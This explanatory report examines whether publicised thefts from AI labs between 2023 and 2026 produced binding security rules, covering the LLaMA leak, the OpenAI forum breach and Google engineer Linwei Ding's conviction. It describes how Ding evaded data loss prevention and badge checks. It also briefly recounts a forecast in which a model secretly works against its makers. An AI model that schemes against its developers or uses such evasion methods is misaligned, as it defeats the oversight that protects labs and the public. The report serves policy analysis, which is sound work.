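# Did security breaches at AI labs lead governments to impose security mandates? The record from 2023 to 2026

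## The prediction that a theft will bring security mandates, and how to test it

Frontier developers, or labs, are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Several security incidents at these companies became public between 2023 and 2026, including a breach of OpenAI's internal forum and the alleged bugging of its offices. Two forecasts from 2024 and 2025 describe a future in which China steals from the leading American lab and the US government takes more control of the labs' security.

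The prediction matters to people who want tighter security, because if a theft reliably leads to rules, they could draft the rules now and wait for a theft. If it doesn't, a model could be stolen while they wait and no rules would follow. Both forecasts put the decisive events in or around 2027, so incidents up to the end of 2026 cannot refute them outright. Those incidents can still test the mechanism on a smaller scale, by showing whether governments impose binding rules after officials learn of a theft from a lab.

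### What a thief would take

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and whoever copies the file can run the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explained that the file is valuable because it contains the results of everything expensive about a model, including the computing power, the data and the improvements in method. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), according to the figure RAND used. The thief also needs the architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but an engineer can leave with it memorised, and an attacker might infer it from the weights.

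A lab can monitor its customers and cut off one who asks for help with a weapon, but it can't do either to someone who runs a stolen copy of the model on their own machines. The defender's main advantage is that the weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, and a transfer of that size is easier to notice or block than the transfer of a stolen document.

Labs also have algorithmic secrets worth stealing, the methods that get a better model out of the same hardware. These are much harder to protect, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. A competitor can also use distillation, training its own model on the outputs of the lab's model, to copy abilities without breaking into the lab's servers or taking weights.

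### The RAND security levels

RAND's 2024 work also introduced the scale people now use to discuss lab security. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs, and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one. A system's security level (SL) is defined by the strongest kind of attacker it can probably keep out.

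| Level | What the system can probably stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups that make only a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
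| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, in operations they can mount more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the best of those institutions | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

The requirements rise more sharply at the higher levels. SL2 is mostly good industry practice, applied everywhere. At SL3 a lab has to assume that an attacker may already work there. At SL4 it can no longer trust ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and at SL5 it keeps the weights, except those in production use, on a network with no outside connection. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and that a lab would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it. The experts disagreed considerably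 about these upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder one of the most capable states if it made the theft a priority.

RAND offered the levels as guidance for security teams and said they were not a compliance regime, but they have become a common measure anyway. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) uses RAND's terminology and sets out requirements for the highest level, and outside observers rate the labs on the same scale.

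The scale shows how large a response a Chinese theft would require. A rule requiring labs to reach SL2 would be a security mandate, but it would do almost nothing to stop the attacker in either forecast.

### What the two forecasts say would move the government

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional leading lab called OpenBrain. The lab is at SL2 in early 2026 and reaches SL3 by the middle of the year. In February 2027 it shows the government a new model, Agent-2, which is only a little worse than the best human hackers and can run in thousands of copies at once. A staffer draws up options for the president, up to nationalisation. The president holds off but adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense.

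AI 2027 describes a scenario in which China uses an insider's credentials to access about 25 servers and copies roughly 4 per cent of the model's weights from each. The active operation takes less than two hours. The White House responds by putting OpenBrain, the fictional lab that built the model, on a "shorter leash" and adding military and intelligence staff to its security team.

A demonstration of hacking skill prompts the first security terms in the contract, before the theft. In May 2027 the contract adds a requirement for security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models, but by then officials think the weights are safe and are worried about algorithmic secrets. The largest extension of state control, a joint Oversight Committee in October, comes after a whistleblower leaks a memo suggesting that a later model is working against its makers. Up to that point the government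 has acted by contract and executive pressure, without a new security statute. The *AI 2027* summary says that the theft prompts "additional U.S. government involvement" and that the government "separately wants to gain more control".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had sent the company's board a memo about its security, published his essay series *Situational Awareness* in 2024. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he compared the labs' defences to those of random startups and predicted that the government would eventually "demand a security crackdown". In that passage, he attributed the crackdown to the arms race on the cusp of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, rather than to any single theft.

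Theft has a bigger part in the chapter *IV. The Project*, which predicts some form of government-run AI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner lists several causes, including continued startling leaps by models, a consensus among scientists, executives and officials, and a frightening demonstration, perhaps of a model that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems by itself. He twice mentions the discovery that China has infiltrated the labs, saying first that it will "perhaps" cause a big stir and later that it is "fairly likely to be a major factor in the ultimate trigger". He compares the process to the spring of 2020, when American officials dismissed Covid for weeks and then shut down the country and spent trillions. He expects the result to look something like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, with labs that "voluntarily" merge into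 a national effort.

In both texts, then, the government is already alarmed by what the models can do, and the theft makes it intervene sooner or more forcefully. Neither claims that a theft would be enough by itself. Aschenbrenner wrote that stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe behind them would not do much for China, so a 2023 breach that led to no rules is weak evidence against him. A 2026 breach is a much stronger test of the prediction, because by then the models were far more capable and officials knew it.

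### Which incidents and which rules count

In a theft incident, a person takes, or tries to take, weights, designs or other secrets from a developer. In a containment failure, the developer's own model acts on outside systems that it was not meant to touch, and the victims are usually people outside the lab. If Congress passed a law because a lab's model had broken into somebody's servers, that would be good evidence that incidents can lead governments to act, but poor evidence that thefts do. The remedies overlap, however. Aschenbrenner calls security the first line of defence against an uncontrolled AI as well, since an isolated data centre also makes it harder for a model to escape. A rule can therefore protect weights even if no theft prompted it.

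The government response that matters here is a security mandate, which is a legally binding requirement on a developer's security, backed by a penalty or some other means of enforcement. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges the company to make or keep. A later RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), noted that several labs had published voluntary security frameworks, but found no assurance that a lab would stick to its framework once security conflicted with commercial goals.

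Contracts are hard to classify as mandates, and *AI 2027* depends on them. Mitch and colleagues treat the Defense Department's cybersecurity clause for contractors as a compliance regime, alongside the statutes on nuclear plants. That seems right, because a contractor that ignores the clause can lose its business. But a contract binds only the company that signs it, so the terms imposed on OpenBrain would count as a mandate on that lab alone until its competitors signed something similar.

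Prosecuting an engineer for stealing trade secrets does not count as a security mandate, because it applies an existing law to the engineer and leaves the lab's security duties unchanged.

Mitch and colleagues examined US security regimes in several industries and found that some followed repeated incidents while others were preventive. In the electricity industry, a 1965 power failure that cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States led to voluntary reliability standards. Those standards became mandatory only after further blackouts, including the largest in 2003, led Congress to pass the Energy Policy Act of 2005. By contrast, the government regulated high-risk chemical plants, which had more than 89 million Americans living or working within two miles of them, before any disaster. The legal authority for the chemical rules expired in 2023, so a mandate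 can also end without an incident. Because mandates can arise either way, a rule that appears some months after a breach may not have been caused by it.

### Four tests for calling an incident a trigger

An incident is the trigger of a rule if officials would not have made the rule without it, or not at that time or in that form. Nobody can rerun the year without the incident, so the claim has to rest on indirect evidence. Four tests together make a reasonable case:

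1. The makers of the rule knew about the incident before they made it.
2. The makers, or the text of the rule, cite the incident.
3. The content of the rule addresses the weakness that the incident exposed.
4. The rule was not already on its way.

Whether and when officials learned of a breach matters more than when it happened. A lab can keep a breach secret, and RAND points out that most operations by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. A breach that officials had not heard of cannot have led them to impose a mandate, even if the mandate came soon after it.

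When a mandate cites a breach, that is weak evidence that the breach caused it, because a legislator who has wanted a bill for years will readily cite a recent scandal to support it. A breach can also lead to a mandate that doesn't mention it, since officials who act on classified intelligence may cite nothing. This is one reason to look at what the mandate requires as well. If a law passed after the theft of a lab's designs only requires labs to publish safety plans, something other than the theft probably shaped it.

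It is usually hardest to establish whether the rule was already on its way before the breach, and more cases depend on this than on any other question. The evidence is in earlier drafts, bills, consultations and speeches. The verdict can be mixed. If a breach got an existing bill passed a year sooner or added a clause to it, the breach caused the earlier date or the clause, and the rest of the law has other causes.

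### A worked example: the Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021

On May 8, 2021, the Colonial Pipeline Company announced that it had halted its pipeline because of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. The shutdown temporarily disrupted supplies of gasoline and other fuels throughout the US East Coast, according to a notice the Department of Homeland Security issued that September (DHS, 2021).

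The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the DHS agency that screens airline passengers, also oversees pipeline security. On May 27, nineteen days after Colonial's announcement, it issued a first directive, *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01* (2021). The directive took effect the next day and covered the owners and operators of pipelines and liquefied natural gas facilities that TSA had designated as critical. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, they had to report cyber incidents to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and review their own defences. As part of the review, companies had to identify gaps, work out remedies and send the results to TSA and CISA.

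The second directive followed on July 20, a little over ten weeks after Colonial's announcement. It went further than the first, requiring operators to adopt specific protections against ransomware, prepare a contingency and recovery plan, and review the design of their computer networks. The details were not public, and DHS (2022) notes that the specific requirements in one later version were restricted information.

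TSA could move this fast because it needed no new law. According to the National Security Archive's *Cyber Brief* (2021), an existing statute lets the agency issue an emergency directive if its head determines that transportation security is under immediate threat, and the Transportation Security Oversight Board then has 90 days to ratify it. The board, chaired by the deputy secretary of homeland security, ratified the first directive on July 3 and the second on August 17. DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021) records that the Department of Energy, which has no seat on the board, reviewed the first directive and agreed with it.

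The Colonial case clearly meets the knowledge criterion, since the company had announced the attack and drivers could see the effects. The evidence on citation is good, though it comes more from the rule's makers than from the rule itself. The first directive opens with a general phrase about "the ongoing cybersecurity threat to pipeline systems", but the notices around it cite the attack explicitly. One has a background section headed with the Colonial attack, and DHS (2025) states that TSA issued its initial directives "in response to the Colonial Pipeline incident".

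The content of the directives fits less closely. The first directive matches the attack only partly, because its reporting duties and named coordinator help the government learn of the next attack sooner but do not stop ransomware. The second directive, which requires protections and a recovery plan, comes much closer to addressing what went wrong in May.

One test is whether a rule was already coming before the attack. TSA had held its emergency power since its founding statute of 2001, but its cybersecurity guidance for pipelines had been voluntary. The first directive has a space for listing any earlier order it replaces, and TSA entered "Not Applicable" there. The National Security Archive described the directives as a pivot in the government's approach since the Colonial attack. It is conceivable that TSA already had a draft, since nineteen days is a short time to produce a directive.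 But if the draft had sat unused until the fuel stopped, the attack would still explain the timing. Taken together, the four tests indicate that the attack triggered the directives.

The attack explains why these rules exist and when they were issued, but the companies they regulate influenced their later form at least as much. Pipeline operators complained that the second directive was too prescriptive, and in July 2022 TSA reissued it in a form that set outcomes and gave companies more choice about how to reach them. MSSP Alert's *TSA Adds 3 Security Requirements for Oil and Natural Gas Pipeline Owners* reported that each operator now had to carry out an implementation plan approved by TSA. The oversight board ratified the revision on August 19, 2022, according to DHS (2023). The directives expire unless TSA renews them, which it has done repeatedly. CyberScoop's *TSA extends cyber requirements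 for pipeline owners* described another one-year extension of both, just before the change of president in January 2025.

Imposing a mandate was also easier after Colonial than it would be after a theft from an AI lab, because an agency already had emergency powers over pipelines and the harm was obvious. Copying a file of weights doesn't interrupt the lab's service or cause a shortage. A closer parallel is a Chinese campaign of intrusions into US gas pipelines between 2011 and 2013, described in an official alert that DHS cites in a footnote to its published notice on the second directive. TSA had the same emergency power during that campaign and for eight years after it, but issued no binding cybersecurity directive to pipeline companies until a ransomware attack interrupted the gasoline supply.

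## Two early incidents: Meta's leaked LLaMA weights and the breach of OpenAI's internal forum

Two incidents from early 2023 are a first test of the prediction. Internet users got hold of the weights of LLaMA, a language model made by Meta, and a hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from a staff forum. Anyone in Washington could read about the LLaMA leak within days, but OpenAI kept the forum breach from the public until a newspaper reported it in July 2024.

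### How LLaMA got out

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI), a set of four models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Google and OpenAI let outsiders use their newest models only through a website or a programming interface, but Meta gave the weights themselves to people who applied. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta considered applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories case by case, and its licence allowed only noncommercial use.

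On Friday, March 3, somebody posted a link to download LLaMA on the message board 4chan. The link was to a torrent, which lets people copy data from one another's computers without a central server. It spread fast, and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called LLaMA the most powerful language model then available to the public. Al-Sibai's *Facebook’s Powerful ChatGPT Competitor Leaks on 4Chan* says the leaker was most likely someone to whom Meta had given early access.

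Meta did not deny the leak. It sent takedown requests, and one copy on the code-hosting site GitHub went offline after a copyright notice, but the torrents kept circulating. The company also defended how it released models, and Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue with open research.

Three months later, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In the letter, dated June 6, 2023, they asked nine questions and gave him nine days to answer. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted those researchers, and what safeguards it had put in place to prevent redistribution. They also asked whether Meta had considered keeping the weights and letting researchers use the model through an interface or in a restricted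 environment.

The senators treated the episode mainly as a bad release decision. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They listed dangers such as spam, fraud, malware and harassment, and did not mention China or any other foreign government. The misuse they could document was mild, with people using LLaMA to generate profiles and automate conversations on Tinder.

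The letter had no legal force, and Meta did not change course. Zuckerberg declined to discuss it with VentureBeat but reaffirmed the company's commitment to open science. Later that month, VentureBeat reported that Meta was moving to make LLaMA available for commercial use, which would spread the technology more widely than the original programme for researchers had.

### Why the leak says little about a theft of closed weights

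If Al-Sibai's explanation is right, an approved recipient passed on a LLaMA file that Meta had already sent out, and nobody had to break into Meta to get it. The RAND levels apply to systems that a lab controls, but these copies were on other people's computers, so a rule requiring Meta to harden its own servers would not have prevented the leak. A rule on who may receive weights might have helped, but that is a rule about publication, and it would not affect a lab that never shares its weights.

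Meta also had less to lose than a closed lab would. The senators pointed out that its chief AI scientist had called open models key to Meta's commercial success, so the leak took away the company's control over distribution without destroying the product. OpenAI or Anthropic would lose much of what they sell if a competitor could run their best model. That would give them more reason to ask the government for help, and officials more reason to treat the loss as a national one. A foreign intelligence service that wanted LLaMA in February 2023 could probably have found a researcher willing to share it.

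The leak did push some people towards tighter control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the spread of models with unknown capabilities was leading policy conversations towards controlling both the models and the computers that train them. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now in the worst position, because it was still fairly closed to the public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. But both were arguing about how open a developer should be, a question that a theft from a closed lab would not raise.

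The leak easily passes the first of the four tests for a trigger, because the senators knew about it and wrote to Meta because of it. The second and third tests can't be applied, since the inquiry led to no rule that could cite the leak or contain a remedy that fits it. The fourth would have been hard to pass even if Congress had passed an AI law that summer, because the leak would have been one influence among many. Three weeks before the letter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the same subcommittee that he agreed with calls for a new AI regulator.

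### A hacker reads OpenAI's forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Two people familiar with the incident gave this account anonymously to The New York Times, whose article The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

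OpenAI therefore lost algorithmic secrets. Neither the company nor the Times's sources said which designs the posts described, so it is unclear how much the hacker learned.

OpenAI executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reported that they also told the board. The executives decided not to announce the breach publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI or other law enforcement. They thought the hacker was a private person and knew of nothing that linked him or her to a foreign state, so they saw no danger to national security.

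The reason for not going public is an ordinary commercial one, and it makes sense if a company owes an explanation only to people whose data it has lost. The reason for not calling the FBI is weaker, because a company investigating alone can't easily tell whether a hacker works for an intelligence service or will sell to one. The FBI was better placed to find out. No public evidence contradicts the executives' judgment, but they kept the breach from law enforcement, so no investigator could check it.

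### Whether OpenAI had to tell anyone

OpenAI probably had no general legal duty to report the theft. State breach-notification laws, including California's, cover breaches of personal information, and the hacker apparently took none. In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose serious cyber incidents, but the breach happened before then, and OpenAI was privately held. A 2022 law required operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks to CISA, but only once the agency issued a final rule, which it had not done when the Times published its story. A contract could still have required OpenAI to notify a customer or partner.

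The gap matters for any theory in which a theft shocks the government into acting. In *AI 2027*, the White House learns of the theft and responds, but in 2023 OpenAI could decide whether to tell the government about its breach, and it might have expected new rules to follow if it did.

### Aschenbrenner's memo and his dismissal

One employee alarmed about OpenAI's security was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*. He worked on the company's superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo in 2023 describing OpenAI's security as "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or key algorithmic secrets. By his account, he showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of members of the leadership, who mostly found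 it helpful, and then sent it to a couple of board members after a "major security incident" a few weeks later.

He said he learned days later that the leadership was very unhappy, apparently because the board had been pressing it about security. Human resources gave him an official warning for going to the board, and a human resources employee told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

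The Times reported that Aschenbrenner sent the memo to the board after the forum breach, and that he had alluded to that breach on the podcast. The dates leave some doubt about whether he meant that breach. He did not say when the "major security incident" took place, and a footnote to the transcript withdraws an earlier link to the wrong event. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, wrote that Aschenbrenner joined the superalignment team when it was newly launched. OpenAI announced that team in July 2023, three months after it told staff about the forum breach. If he was not at the company before then, he must have been describing another incident, and OpenAI would have had two serious ones that year.

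OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. By his account, he was accused of leaking a brainstorming document about how to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people. He had removed a reference to a future computing cluster and then shared the document with three outside researchers for feedback, which he called normal practice at the time. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He said OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming during its investigation and objected to his discussing policy with outsiders.

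He linked his dismissal to the memo because the company told him at the time that the earlier warning was why it was dismissing him instead of just warning him again. OpenAI denied the link. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work.

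These accounts can't both be right about the memo, and no public document settles the matter. Aschenbrenner's version is detailed and includes unflattering facts, such as his lack of tact. But he told it in the same month that he published his essays and launched an investment fund based on the same ideas. OpenAI had its own reputation to protect and has not published its grounds for firing him in comparable detail.

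His complaint stayed inside the company until after he had left. He told Patel that he had refused to sign a non-disclosure agreement OpenAI had tied to nearly $1 million of equity, which left him free to mention the incident publicly. He did so a month before the Times described the breach. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* immediately reported his remark about a major security incident, and OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment.

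### What Congress did once it knew

The Times published its story on July 4, 2024. On July 22, Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues sent OpenAI a letter with twelve questions for Altman to answer by August 13. Citing the Times article in a footnote, they asked how the company prevented hackers or foreign adversaries from stealing a model, research or intellectual property. They also asked whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity. They did not ask why OpenAI had kept the breach from the FBI.

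Most of the letter was about other controversies. The press had reported that OpenAI rushed its safety tests and made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. The senators also asked how OpenAI planned to meet the voluntary safety and security commitments it had made to the Biden administration in July 2023. They cited no legal security standard that the company might have broken.

OpenAI replied on July 31. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reported that the company reaffirmed its pledge to devote 20 per cent of its computing power to safety research, promised not to enforce most non-disparagement agreements, and cited its new Safety and Security Committee. The article does not mention the breach. The reply also described an "Integrity Line", introduced in March 2024 for staff to raise concerns anonymously, and an employee handbook that allowed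 them to go to government agencies.

The letters that followed in August dealt mostly with employees' freedom to speak. Grassley (2024) asked for records about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. Warren and Trahan (2024) asked about whistleblower protection and Altman's outside investments, and listed bills they had already introduced to protect whistleblowers in other fields. Such protection could help officials learn of a hidden breach sooner, but it would not require a lab to keep intruders out.

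On September 17, 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from former insiders, including Helen Toner, who had served on OpenAI's board, and William Saunders, who had worked on its technical staff (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of AI*, 2024). Saunders (2024) testified in writing that for long periods vulnerabilities would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This claim was more serious than anything in the Times story, because the forum hacker never reached the models. By Saunders's account, OpenAI would have fallen short of SL3, which RAND designed to stop that sort of insider.

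According to TechTarget, Saunders told the senators that every company in the industry had an incentive to put rapid deployment first, and that "a policy response is needed". Witnesses described a serious lack of federal regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024). Neither the hearing nor the letters led to a security mandate. In August 2026, members of Congress were still calling for federal guardrails in a U.S. House of Representatives letter to OpenAI about a different incident. No federal agency appears to have announced an investigation into the forum breach.

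### What OpenAI changed by itself

OpenAI told Jackson that it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" and continued to invest in security, but it didn't describe the fix. It had made more visible changes shortly before the Times story, forming the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and in June appointing Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, to its board. Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* noted that the appointment came a few weeks before the breach became public, so public reaction can't explain it. The company's private knowledge of the breach may have played a part, though more than a year had passed. Matt Knight, its head of security, told the Times that OpenAI had started investing in security years before ChatGPT.

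### The four tests and the fifteen months of silence

Officials did not know about the forum breach between April 2023, when OpenAI told its staff, and July 2024, so it fails the first test for that period. It could not have triggered any measure they adopted in those fifteen months, including President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. This is slightly uncertain because the Times reported only that OpenAI had not told law enforcement. An executive could have privately told someone else in government, but no evidence has emerged that anyone did.

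After July 4, 2024, officials knew about the breach, and the Schatz letter shows that at least five senators connected it with the risk of foreign theft. They also asked about the relevant safeguards, those that keep outsiders away from research and models. But the letter only requested information. As with LLaMA, no rule resulted, so the tests on citation and content could not be applied.

The news was also unlikely to cause much alarm when it finally came. OpenAI had long since fixed the flaw, the hacker had taken no weights, and nobody had identified a foreign government behind the attack. Many people in the industry did not yet think a stolen model would be very dangerous. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in June 2024 that her company's latest technology would "probably not" be hugely harmful if someone else owned it.

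Any security rule made after the story would also have had other likely causes. The Star reported that by July 2024 federal officials and state lawmakers were already pushing for rules that would block the release of some AI technologies and fine companies whose products caused harm. Showing that the forum breach led to a later rule would require finding a clause on theft that earlier drafts lacked, or a vote that was held sooner because of the story.

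## The conviction of Google engineer Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential documents about the company's AI data centres while working with two startups in China. Google discovered most of the copying at the end of December 2023, and FBI agents searched his home on January 6, 2024. OpenAI never told the FBI about its forum breach, but in Ding's case the government learned of the theft within days of Google's discovery, knew who the thief was and could see a connection to China.

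### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software that helps its data centres run AI jobs on graphics processing units (GPUs). The job gave him authorised access to hardware and software designs. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on May 21, 2022, and had uploaded more than 1,000 by May 2, 2023. The charges cover uploads between June 2022 and April 17, 2023.

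Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories. Three covered the tensor processing unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip: the internal specifications of its main components, the design of the chips and the machines that hold them, and the software that spreads work across them. Two covered Google's custom GPU machines and their software. The other two covered the SmartNIC, Google's network card for moving data quickly between machines, and its software.

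None of the categories included a model's weights, so nobody could have used the documents to run Google's Gemini, but they would have helped someone build the kind of data centre that trains such a model. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reported that, in a prosecutor's summary of the expert testimony, the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process". That could be very useful in China, where US restrictions limit access to advanced GPUs.

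Figures for the size of the theft vary. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, and says the case focused on 105 of those documents. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives a figure of more than two thousand pages containing trade secrets, which is probably the combined length of those 105 documents.

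### How Google's controls missed the copying

Google logged employees' activity on its network and used a data loss prevention system to monitor certain transfers in and out. According to the government, the company restricted the most sensitive documents to people whose jobs involved them and limited network access for staff travelling in China. It also compared door-badge records with login locations, so an employee who badged into a California office while logging in from abroad would set off an "Impossible Location Signal".

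Ding copied material from Google's files into the Apple Notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* says this evaded Google's data loss prevention system, but doesn't explain why. Presumably the system checked for Google's own files, and a PDF made from pasted notes did not resemble one. Google's logs recorded the uploads, but its staff did not notice them until they searched Ding's network history in December 2023, nineteen months after the first upload.

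Google's monitoring did catch a smaller transfer, which Ding made to a second personal account on about December 2, 2023, while he was in China. Six days later he told a Google investigator that he had wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and did not mention the earlier files or the startups. According to the evidence at trial, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, which means he did so after signing the statement.

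On about December 29, Google learned that Ding had pitched a Chinese startup as its chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing the month before. The company cut off his access, searched his history and reviewed video from the entrance to his building. The video showed another employee scanning Ding's badge on three days in December when he was in China. The scans could have triggered the location alarm if Ding had logged in from China on those days, but prosecutors did not say whether the alarm went off.

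Ding had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7. Google staff collected his laptop on January 4, and the FBI searched his home on January 6.

Google's protection of these documents fell short of RAND's SL3, although the company may guard its weights more closely than its design papers.

### Rongshu and Zhisuan

In June 2022, less than a month after Ding's first upload, he received emails from the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, an early-stage company that wanted to speed up machine learning on GPUs. The emails indicated that Rongshu had offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and stock. Ding stayed in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and helped the company seek investment.

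By the end of May 2023 he had founded and was running a second company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. It proposed to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips, which was close to his work at Google. MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup programme, agreed to invest through an affiliate in return for 7 per cent of the company. In November 2023 Ding sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that mentioned Google's platform of ten thousand chips, followed by the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

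The evidence of a link to the Chinese state dates from late 2023, when Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and promised to help China match the international level in computing infrastructure. An internal Zhisuan memo from December showed that the company meant to sell to government agencies and universities. But according to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the secrets to anyone.

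### From four charges to fourteen

The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. Attorney General Merrick Garland announced the charges on March 6, 2024, the day of the arrest, and said that thefts of AI technology could put national security at risk. He and the other officials quoted in the announcement promised to pursue thieves, but none proposed new requirements for companies that might be targeted.

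In February 2025 a grand jury returned the superseding indictment, which charged Ding with two counts for each of the seven categories of trade secrets, one of theft and one of economic espionage. Both offences come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. For theft, prosecutors must show that the defendant meant to give an economic benefit to someone other than the owner, and knew or intended that the offence would harm the owner. For espionage, they must show that the defendant knew or intended that the offence would benefit a foreign government, or an instrumentality or agent of one. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* gives the maximum penalty as 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine for each theft count, and 15 years and a $5 million fine for each espionage count.

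Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges because no foreign government had sponsored the theft and he had disclosed nothing. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, ruling that the statute requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure. But Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* quotes his view that it "seems dubious" that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese state instead of himself. At a hearing in April 2025, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

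The trial took eleven days. On January 29, 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts.

### The argument that these were not trade secrets

Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets, so he might have been a bad employee but was not a criminal. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) gives the legal definition of a trade secret they relied on. The information must be secret, its owner must have taken reasonable steps to protect it, and it must have economic value because it is secret.

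The defence said the documents failed all three conditions. The lawyers argued that Google had already published much of the technology in patents, and that its "Confidential" labels were unreliable and one was on an image of a cartoon. They also said the documents were worth little alone, because the value came from the billions of dollars Google had spent building the data centres. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported their claim that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files Ding copied. They added that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell any of them.

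The jury rejected these arguments, and Chhabria later upheld the theft verdicts. To convict Ding, prosecutors had to persuade the jury that Google's security had been reasonable, so the indictment describes its guards, cameras, badges, logs and training at length. This put the government in an odd position, because an official arguing for a security mandate would have cited the same theft as evidence that the security was inadequate.

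### How the espionage convictions fell

The espionage counts failed because the clearest evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from autumn 2023, months after he finished the main uploads in early May. Prosecutors said a jury could infer that he had planned this from the start. At a hearing in May 2026, Chhabria called that inference "too great a leap".

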